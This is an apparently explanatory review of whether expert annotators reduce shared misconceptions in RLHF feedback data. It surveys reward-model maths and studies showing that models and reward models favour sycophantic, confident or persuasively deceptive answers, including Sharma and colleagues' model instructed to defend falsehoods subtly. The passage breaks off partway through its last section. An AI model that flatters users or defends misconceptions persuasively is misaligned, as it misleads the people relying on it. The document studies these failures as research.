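# Do expert annotators reduce shared misconceptions in AI feedback data?

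## How human judgments train a model, and why shared errors survive averaging

An AI language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it to give answers that people find helpful, accurate and safe. For much of this second stage, they rely on annotators (or raters), whom they pay to judge or compare the model's answers. The best-known way to train a model on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers build a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

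If only a few raters hold a false belief, the others outvote them. A shared misconception is a false belief so common among raters that adding more raters does not remove the error. The labels then favour answers that repeat the belief, and a model trained on those labels can learn it.

Some of the first public feedback datasets came from crowdworkers, whom developers recruit from online labour platforms without regard to subject knowledge. Developers now also hire domain experts, who have professional training in the subject of the answers they judge. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noted in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting human specialists to label data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels among the remedies when raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Fluency, length and confidence are surface cues, which are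 easily seen features that can sway a judgment of correctness. Someone who knows the right answer has less need of these cues, so there is good reason to expect fewer errors from experts where lay raters simply lack knowledge. This does not help where the experts themselves believe something false.

### Comparing two answers

In the usual task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that this task is used because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others offer an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred and discard the strength of the preference before training.

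An answer only has to be better than the other one to win. If both answers say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, choosing between them cannot penalize that claim.

Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA used a specialist version of the task to build a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five raters. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. They scored each pair on a scale from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified the score in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

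### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model that developers train on such comparisons to give any answer a single score. The standard recipe rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in two steps. Give each answer a positive "strength", and let the chance that a judge prefers A to B be A's strength divided by the sum of both. Then write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number. The result is

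P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring answer's chance approaches 100% as the gap grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

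Suppose now that answer A says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, answer B correctly says it is not, and 70% of raters prefer A. The best fit sets the formula equal to 0.7, which happens when

rA − rB = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The reward model gives the false answer the higher score because it has correctly learned what the raters prefer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early form of the method, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on the judgments of non-expert contractors, who compared video clips one or two seconds long. They allowed for only one kind of human error, assuming that a rater had a 10% chance of answering at random. This assumption is sensible for slips of attention, but it slightly amplifies a shared misconception. If the votes favour a false answer by 70 to 30 and a tenth of them are treated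 as coin tosses, the remaining votes must favour it by more than 70 to 30, so the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to about 0.96.

### Raising the score

The last step changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem:

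new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β expresses how strongly training pushes the model towards higher reward. If the starting model gives each of the two answers about the Great Wall half the time, then with β = 1 the trained model gives the false answer 70% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. Larger values of β amplify that preference, so the model gives the false answer 84% of the time with β = 2 and 93% with β = 3.

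The effect also depends heavily on what the model learned before RLHF. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the shift shrinks towards zero when the starting model almost never gives the false answer. A model that gives it 2% of the time would give it a little under 5% of the time after training at β = 1, but about 21% at β = 3. Misleading labels therefore do the most damage where the model was already unsure.

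These results assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the top score. Drawing more answers made the selected one more likely to repeat the mistake on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

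The experiments therefore showed how reward affected behaviour, but not what the original raters believed. One explanation Shapira and colleagues offer is that raters sometimes share the user's misconception and reward the answer that matches their own view. Another is that raters find agreement more supportive, whatever they believe. Domain experts would be a natural remedy for the first cause if they did not share the misconception, but they would probably not help with the second.

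### Why more raters do not help

Hiring more raters seems an obvious precaution. Suppose n raters each score an answer's accuracy and a developer takes the average. The expected squared distance between that average and the truth is

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the shared bias, the gap between the truth and the average score that the whole pool of possible raters would give. The variance σ² measures how widely individual raters scatter around that average. Random error, which varies independently from one rater to the next, is in the second term and shrinks as n grows. The first term does not contain n, so adding raters does not reduce it. If an answer deserves 3 out of 10, the pool on average gives it 6, and raters scatter with σ = 2, then one rater has an expected squared error of 13. Five raters bring it to 9.8 and a hundred to 9.04, but no number of raters can bring it below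 9.

In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) measured both terms in a small task unrelated to AI. Participants recruited online saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and estimated how many there were. For groups of untrained participants, the variance term was 0.10 and the squared bias was 0.045, so even a very large crowd would have missed the true number by about a fifth. Other participants first did twelve practice rounds, learning the correct count after each guess. Their variance term was 0.024 and their squared bias was 0.003, so a very large crowd of them would have missed by about one twentieth.

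Training can remove most of a shared bias, as it did here over twelve rounds of correct feedback. But if a profession's textbooks contain an error, the feedback its students receive would probably reduce the scatter among their answers while moving the whole group towards the wrong one.

When raters vote instead of giving scores, taking the majority reduces error if fewer than half of them tend to be wrong and increases it if more than half do. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong about 16% of the time. If 70% of the pool hold the misconception, and every rater votes according to their belief, a majority of five drawn at random is wrong about 84% of the time. That rises to 92% with eleven raters and 98% with twenty-five. A developer who replaces each set of five votes with its majority before fitting the reward model roughly doubles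 the false answer's advantage, from 0.85 to 1.64.

The calculation for raters who are usually right is an instance of a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that each voter must be right more than half the time and that the voters' errors must be independent. Secret voting does not guarantee independence, because people who never meet can still make the same errors if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or use the same methods. Members of a profession tend to share all three. *Jury Theorems* also mentions surrounding conditions, such as noise and heat, that can cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the similar possibility that changes in raters' state while they work systematically distort their labels for AI feedback, and that the distortion persists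 through reward modelling.

Good overall accuracy can hide shared misconceptions. Suppose that on nine of every ten questions, 70% of raters are right, and on the tenth, 70% share a misconception. A single rater gets 66% of all the questions right, a majority of five gets 77%, and a majority of twenty-five gets 89%. A developer watching that figure would conclude that the extra raters were worth paying for. That would be true for most questions, but on every tenth question the labels would have gone from mostly wrong to almost always wrong.

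Agreement among raters doesn't protect against shared errors either. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of majorities with their accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many different forms. Routine quality control can even remove the evidence of a mistake. For every pair of answers, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. If three out of five specialists held a false belief, this rule would usually discard the judgments of the two who knew better. Inter-rater reliability, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, was very high for the remaining labels, at 0.894 out of a possible 1 for the science and mathematics raters with degrees and 0.896 for the general raters. Wang and colleagues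 attribute this partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

A stricter test would check whether raters are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that captures those views, disagreement is mostly random error and averaging recovers the signal. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect suggests that screening for consistency is worth doing. It would not catch a misconception, though, because a rater with a firm false belief understands the question and gives the same answer every time.

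### Three kinds of error

Experts improve the labels when the false belief is less common among them than among lay people. Professional training corrects some errors that lay people make, but leaves others that both groups share. It can also introduce errors, when a profession teaches something false about which outsiders have no particular opinion. The table assigns invented but plausible shares to each kind of error and converts them with the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive number means the reward model scores the false answer above the true one.

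| Who makes the error | Lay people who prefer the false answer | Experts who prefer it | False answer's advantage with lay labels | With expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people only | 70% | 10% | +0.85 | −2.20 |
| Both groups | 70% | 70% | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Experts, through their training | 50% | 90% | 0 | +2.20 |

When only 10% of experts hold the belief, hiring them turns a reward for the false answer into a strong penalty. Developers who pay for credentials have this case in mind. When both groups share the belief, the developer pays more for the same labels. The last row is the worst case because lay people split evenly, so their labels cancel out and leave the model about where pretraining put it, while the experts' labels push it firmly towards the falsehood. Pooling equal numbers of lay people and experts would moderate both extremes, giving the false answer 40% of the votes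 in the first row and 70% in the last.

A developer cannot tell the first and last rows apart from the expert votes alone. In both, nine in ten experts choose the same answer, any two of them agree 82% of the time, and they disagree with the lay raters. To distinguish the two cases, the developer needs more than a count of opinions, such as a record of what later happened to a patient, or a voting method designed to find an informed minority. How often each row occurs is an empirical question. The first column also needs evidence, and an experiment in which crowdworkers judged persuasive defences of common misconceptions provides some.

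### Questions of fact and questions of preference

All of this assumes that one answer is right. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as in choosing between two poems. If 90% of poets prefer one poem and half of the public prefers the other, no one is necessarily mistaken. But raters in the same kind of task also compare answers about drug doses, and a click on the better answer records judgments of taste and judgments of fact in the same way.

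Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater may play. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, they supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

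The best choice of rater differs in each case. Under extension, it is whoever best reproduces the designers' judgments. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. A pharmacist who correctly disagreed with the designers about a dose would hurt her chances in such a screening. When judgments serve as evidence about facts, the best rater has relevant knowledge. Coyne's example is judging whether a model's statement about medication dosage is correct. When judgments serve as evidence about community standards, the best raters are a representative pool or people with a good sense of what others think. Under authority, professional knowledge does not qualify someone as a rater, because raters' standing comes from random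 or representative selection.

Domain experts can reduce misconceptions only in the second of these roles, and only when the evidence concerns facts. Coyne regards agreement between raters as a suitable check for factual questions, because it suggests that they are converging on a real standard. He also thinks that reasoning like Condorcet's can justify a simple yes-or-no result. Both recommendations depend on most of the experts being right about the question, since experts would agree just as much if 90% of them had learned the same mistake.

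Coyne also proposes that developers split annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and its own way of combining their judgments. For medical answers, clinicians could judge whether the dose is right and someone else could judge whether the tone is kind. This costs more than collecting one overall preference, but it would let a developer see whether clinicians chose an answer for its facts or its manner, which an overall preference does not record.

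## Crowdworkers judging persuasive defences of common misconceptions

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic tested how well lay raters resist a well-argued falsehood. They showed crowdworkers a user's false belief and two replies, one correcting it and one defending it, and asked which reply was better. No domain experts took part, so the results are a lay baseline for judging what experts might add.

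### The misconceptions and the replies

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and diet claims. The language model GPT-4 generated the rest, and one researcher checked them using web searches and GPT-4.

The researchers sorted the claims into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, gave to "true" when asked whether each claim was true. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claims that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States, that the keto diet was developed for weight loss, and that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational.

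This scale is based on the probability that one language model, Claude 2, gave each claim of being true, not on how many people believe it. The model gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance, so the first six levels differ only in how close to zero its estimate was. Sharma and colleagues defend the scale as an imperfect guide to how hard the claims are for people to judge, because crowdworkers also did worse at higher levels.

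Some items are debatable. The hardest level includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that we are in a sleep loss epidemic. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true. A dietitian who preferred the reply that agreed with the vegan diet claim might have good reasons, but her choice would count as an error in the experiment.

Each misconception had three kinds of reply:

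- The bare correction was a short line written by a person, such as "That seems wrong to me."
- The explained correction was a paragraph refuting the belief, written by a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.
- The persuasive agreement was a paragraph by the same model, which the researchers had instructed to deceive people subtly and avoid obvious untruths.

For the persuasive agreements, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) scored highest. They don't describe a similar selection for the explained corrections, so the responses defending misconceptions were probably more polished.

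### What the crowdworkers chose

Crowdworkers compared only the explained correction with the persuasive agreement. Five of them judged each pair, giving 1,330 judgments. They had passed two rounds of screening. For the task itself, they received minimal instructions and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

Crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as difficulty rose. The previous section's invented example, in which 70% of lay people prefer the false answer, is therefore too pessimistic for the average item here. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy, but a majority vote would make errors more likely on any misconception where most crowdworkers choose the falsehood.

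Nobody asked the crowdworkers what they had believed beforehand, so their labels don't show whether they already held the misconception. Someone who chose the argument for Georgia's peaches may have already believed it, been persuaded by it, or just found it better written, since the question was which reply was better, not which was true. Knowing the facts would protect an expert against the first two errors. To prevent the third, a developer would do better to change the question than to hire experts.

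Experts might outperform crowdworkers under Sharma and colleagues' ban on looking things up, but some of that advantage could disappear in ordinary annotation work, where raters may be able to search the internet. Wang and colleagues let their raters do so, and a minute's search would answer the question about peaches.

The task may have been easier than real annotation in another respect, because the crowdworkers were judging a stranger's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that labels favour a misconception most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is likely to hold the misconception.

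It is also unclear who the experts would be. The 266 items cover number theory, nutrition, geology, economics and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. A mathematician would know that √2 × √2 = 2, which disproves the claim about irrational numbers, but would be a lay rater on the keto diet. A developer would have to find raters with the right expertise for each claim.

### How the preference model scored the same replies

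Sharma and colleagues then scored the replies with the preference model used to train Claude 2. That preference model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, so its errors do not all come from people. It scored the reply that persuasively agreed with the misconception above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

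The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from comparing a polished paragraph with a single tentative sentence that gives the user no reason to change their mind. Surface cues may explain much of the gap. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models and found that all of them favoured wrong answers stated flatly over wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with the expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

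The 45% figure is more informative because the same model wrote both replies as paragraphs. But the hardest level has only 33 items, so 45% is only about 15 misconceptions, and some of those may be among the debatable ones.

### Picking the best of 4,096 answers

A preference model's scores matter only if they change the answers that users see. Sharma and colleagues measured this effect with best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N answers to the same prompt, the preference model scores each one, and the user receives only the highest-scoring answer. The language model does not change. A larger N has much the same effect as a larger β in RLHF.

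A result by Shapira and colleagues makes the strength of this pressure exact. If an answer scores at least as well as a share U of the answers the model might give, then best-of-N selection multiplies its probability by

N × U^(N−1)

With N = 2, an answer in the middle of the range (U = 0.5) keeps its original probability, and one at the very top becomes twice as likely. With N = 4,096, an answer that outscores 99% of the alternatives has almost no chance of being chosen, because about 40 others in the batch will beat it. The outcome then depends on the few answers with the highest scores, and the reward model's average preference matters much less.

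For this test, the researchers again had the helpful-only model write 4,096 deceptive answers for each misconception. The Claude 2 preference model selected a winner, and Claude 2 judged whether it clearly refuted the false claim. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the winners did not.

The researchers compared this with an idealised preference model that always picks a truthful answer if the batch contains one. It still found no refutation for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. A truthful answer was available for the other three-quarters or so, but the real preference model ranked one first for only about a third of those.

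This is evidence about behaviour, but the conditions were artificial because the researchers had told the model to deceive, which few users do. Across all the misconceptions, selecting answers with the Claude 2 preference model made them more truthful, though less so than selecting with the idealised model did.

Sharma and colleagues also added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for factual accuracy regardless of the user's own beliefs and the assistant agreed. The same preference model then selected truthful answers more often, so it must already have contained some of the information needed to tell true from false, but its ordinary scores gave that information too little weight. For this part of the problem, explicitly asking raters to judge accuracy might help more than using more knowledgeable raters.

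### Agreement in everyday preference data

Few real comparisons involve an argument that someone has optimised to deceive. To find out what raters reward in ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

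P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how strongly that feature sways the raters. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in scores broken down by feature.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Truthfulness and agreement with the user both raised an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement was consistently among the strongest. When a user is wrong, a correction gains from being truthful but loses from disagreeing, so whether it is preferred depends on which effect is larger and on how else the answers differ.

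The agreement feature was broad, however. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", which would include giving a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian or confirming a true statement. The regression cannot separate these cases from agreement with a falsehood.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that separation. They reanalysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from different models and vote on them, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader judged whether each user claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

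The first two columns of figures in the table show the agreeability gap in percentage points. This gap is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last two columns show the number of pairs in which only one answer wrongly agreed with the user.

| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Only the preferred answer wrongly agreed | Only the rejected answer wrongly agreed |
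|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure towards agreement is weak overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Raters also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The pressure therefore depends heavily on who is rating and what they are asked to do.

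This substantially corrects the idea that raters simply like flattery. But the small differences in the last two columns partly reflect how rarely the two answers differed. In about 85% of HH-RLHF pairs, either both answers wrongly agreed with the user or neither did. When only one did, raters preferred it about 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and almost exactly half in Community Alignment. Under the formulas in the previous section, a 58% preference for a false answer would raise how often a model gives that answer from 50% to 72% at β = 3.

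Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the agreeability gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and only +3.4 for valid ones, which goes against the general pattern. The +10.1 figure is based on 375 comparisons, and a preference for gentle corrections over blunt ones would also raise it. Still, false factual claims matter most here, and the reassuring overall average does not show how annotators judge responses to them.

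The AI grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items, but two other AI models grading the same answers agreed with it on only 71% and 78% of the flags for wrongful agreement. If a grader treats the raters' misconception as true, it will count their error as appropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these human labels, so their reanalysis doesn't show how errors in the labels would affect a trained model.

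### Later tests of AI judges and training stages

If lay raters are unreliable on hard misconceptions, a developer might consider replacing them with AI judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Each question had a plain answer and a version rewritten to agree effusively with the user. The majority of three human raters chose the effusive version about half the time, while three commercial language models chose it about 75–85% of the time. Because the questions were matters of opinion, the result does not show how often either group would endorse a false claim, but it gives no reason to expect AI judges to favour agreement less than human raters do.

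Four reward models in the same study chose the effusive version about as often as people did. Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy also persisted in their five reward models. Deleting a single direction from a model's internal activity could reduce the penalty for expressing doubt, but this kind of simple correction did not work well for sycophancy.

Most sycophancy may also begin before models are trained on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) at each stage of their training. They used three benchmarks, one of which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objected. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score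 in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Much of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Stronger AI models, already trained on preferences, had written many of those examples. Some of the human raters' influence may therefore have come through these examples, but Yang and colleagues could not measure how much. They also found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred answers were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

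A developer who hires experts only to correct the comparisons may therefore leave much of the behaviour in place. The experts would need to check the example answers too. Sharma and colleagues had seen signs of this in Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. They argued that a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, but two of the three forms they tracked increased instead.

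## The same AI answers rated by crowdworkers and by more qualified raters

Sharma and colleagues tested only crowdworkers. In two other studies from 2023, crowdworkers and a more qualified group rated the same AI answers, and both times the qualified raters noticed far more factual errors. But the researchers hadn't selected these raters for their training in the subjects of the answers, and in one study they liked long answers at least as much as the crowdworkers did.

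### Confident and hesitant answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. Five language models responded to prompts asking for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and practical instructions, such as how to make sloe gin. The models were also given one of four style instructions, which the raters could not see. One asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive one, and the other two asked for very simple language and very complex language. A baseline set of answers had no style instruction.

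Crowdworkers from the platform Prolific checked 1,500 answers for several kinds of error. The researchers then labelled 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and used these "expert" labels to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Largest share of errors the crowd can have caught |
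|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowd's rate by the researchers' rate. It generously assumes that every answer the crowd marked really was wrong.

The crowd's shortfall grew from about 5 percentage points for hesitant answers to 16 for the baseline and 22 for authoritative ones. The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the most errors in hesitant answers and the researchers finding the fewest there. Hosking and colleagues noticed that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The crowd's shortfall was smaller for complex answers (14 points) than for simple ones (20 points), so complex language did not have the same effect as confidence.

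The researchers' percentages are rough. With 300 answers across five conditions, each condition has about 60, so 12.5% and 24.6% are only about 6 and 14 wrong answers.

Access to the internet did not close the gap. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, which Sharma and colleagues had forbidden. But the crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for seven kinds of error. Their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, leaving little time to look anything up.

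Overall impressions of an answer also seem to have influenced how crowdworkers judged its facts. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them.

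Pooling the votes probably hid some errors that individual workers had found. Hosking and colleagues usually collected four judgments per answer and took the most common one, counting a tie as half an error. If each worker independently spotted an error 30% of the time, this method would count it only about 22% of the time. For rare errors that are easy to miss, a developer would do better to check every answer that even one rater flags.

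Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between ratings from separate groups of crowdworkers. Training on such scores could make a reward model favour confident answers, and Fein and colleagues later found that reward models do favour wrong answers stated flatly. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

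### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled which errors the answers contained. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions and edited them by hand where necessary. Some versions were correct, while others contained minor factual errors (mostly invented names and wrong numbers), major factual errors, or mistakes in spelling or grammar. Each type had a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The answer with major errors to a question about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

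On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 comparisons between these answers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, but the degree could be in any subject, so "graduates" describes them better. In each comparison, raters in both groups chose the answer they thought was better or declared a tie.

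Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a comparison:

expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where 100 Elo points equal a reward gap of about 0.58.

| Version of the answer | Crowd's rating | Graduates' rating |
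|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, one minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Long, grammatical mistakes only | 1015 | 1108 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

Major factual errors lowered a long answer's score by 66 points when the crowd rated it, so the correct version would win about 59% of the time. With the graduates, the drop was 270 points and the correct version would win about 83% of the time. A reward model that fitted these preferences exactly would score the correct answer 0.38 higher with the crowd's labels and 1.55 higher with the graduates'.

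Careless clicking could explain part of the crowd's weak preference, since it pulls every rating towards the starting value of 1000. But halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the graduates. Length therefore affected the crowd's ratings almost as much as the graduates', while major errors affected them only a quarter as much.

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and slightly above long answers whose only fault was their grammar. The graduates rated the answers with major errors lower in both comparisons. Careless clicking would not reverse a preference in this way. Hiring more crowdworkers would not have corrected the ranking, because length, a surface cue, swayed them in the same direction.

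### What the graduates still got wrong

The graduates rated a long answer with one minor error (1137) above a short correct answer (1029), which gives the flawed answer an expected win rate of 65%. This may be sensible if the longer answer is more useful despite an invented name. But the label does not record that reason, and a reward model would learn to score the flawed answer higher.

Wu and Aji also had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For helpfulness, the graduates rated long correct answers 229 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to a 79% win rate for the longer answer. The crowd's gap was only 62 points, which corresponds to a 59% win rate. The graduates even rated long answers with major errors (1015) as slightly more helpful than short correct ones (979).

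Both groups still favored long answers when asked separately about accuracy. The graduates rated long correct answers 140 points higher for accuracy than short correct ones, and the crowdworkers rated them 93 points higher, although neither set contained planted errors. Asking about accuracy also did little to make the crowdworkers notice errors. They gave short answers with major errors 955 points and short correct answers 963.

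This is a problem for Coyne's proposal to split annotation into dimensions, which works only if raters can judge each dimension separately. It also weakens the hope, based on Sharma and colleagues' results, that a clearer question could replace better raters.

The graduates' overall ratings come from only 200 comparisons, in which each version appeared an average of 33 times, compared with 880 for the crowd. A rating based on so few comparisons could easily be off by 50 points, so the 270-point penalty for major errors is much more reliable than the 108-point advantage of a long answer with a minor error. Ratings also start at 1000 and move only a little after each comparison, so the graduates' ratings had less chance to spread out, and the table probably understates how strong their preferences were.

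### Expertise, education and care

Both studies are weak evidence about domain experts. Wu and Aji left out questions on mathematics and coding because judging them would require specialist knowledge. Specialist training therefore had little chance to affect the ratings. For example, raters could doubt the advice about coffee without medical training.

The graduates may have read more carefully. They took about two minutes over each comparison, whereas the interface only required crowdworkers to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Education, higher pay or working in a small team could also have helped. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which made the difference.

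Hosking and colleagues had strong reason to label the answers carefully, but they knew their own hypothesis and could tell from reading an answer whether it sounded confident. If they searched harder for errors in the authoritative answers, they would have widened the gap they expected to find. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Their main conclusion does not depend entirely on those labels. The crowd marked errors in hesitant answers about three times as often as in authoritative ones. Unless telling a model to sound authoritative cut its errors by about two-thirds, the crowd was reacting to something other than factual accuracy.

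Neither study measured what raters believed. Careful reading helps a rater catch a false statement they would otherwise overlook, but it doesn't help them catch one they believe. The studies therefore support paying for attentive raters, but they don't show that the graduates held fewer misconceptions.

To separate the effects of care and knowledge, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could give some lay people the time and pay that experts usually receive, and give some experts the three minutes that crowdworkers had.

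### Domain experts and crowdworkers on ordinary prompts

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened domain experts in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Jha looked mainly at the 2,885 comparisons on which both groups were internally unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because raters tend to be unanimous on easier comparisons.

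That looks like a substantial effect of expertise, but chance could produce something similar. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Suppose crowdworkers and experts had identical tastes, and 80% of each group preferred the same answer on every comparison. The crowdworker pair and the expert pair would still choose opposite winners in 11% of the comparisons where each pair was unanimous.

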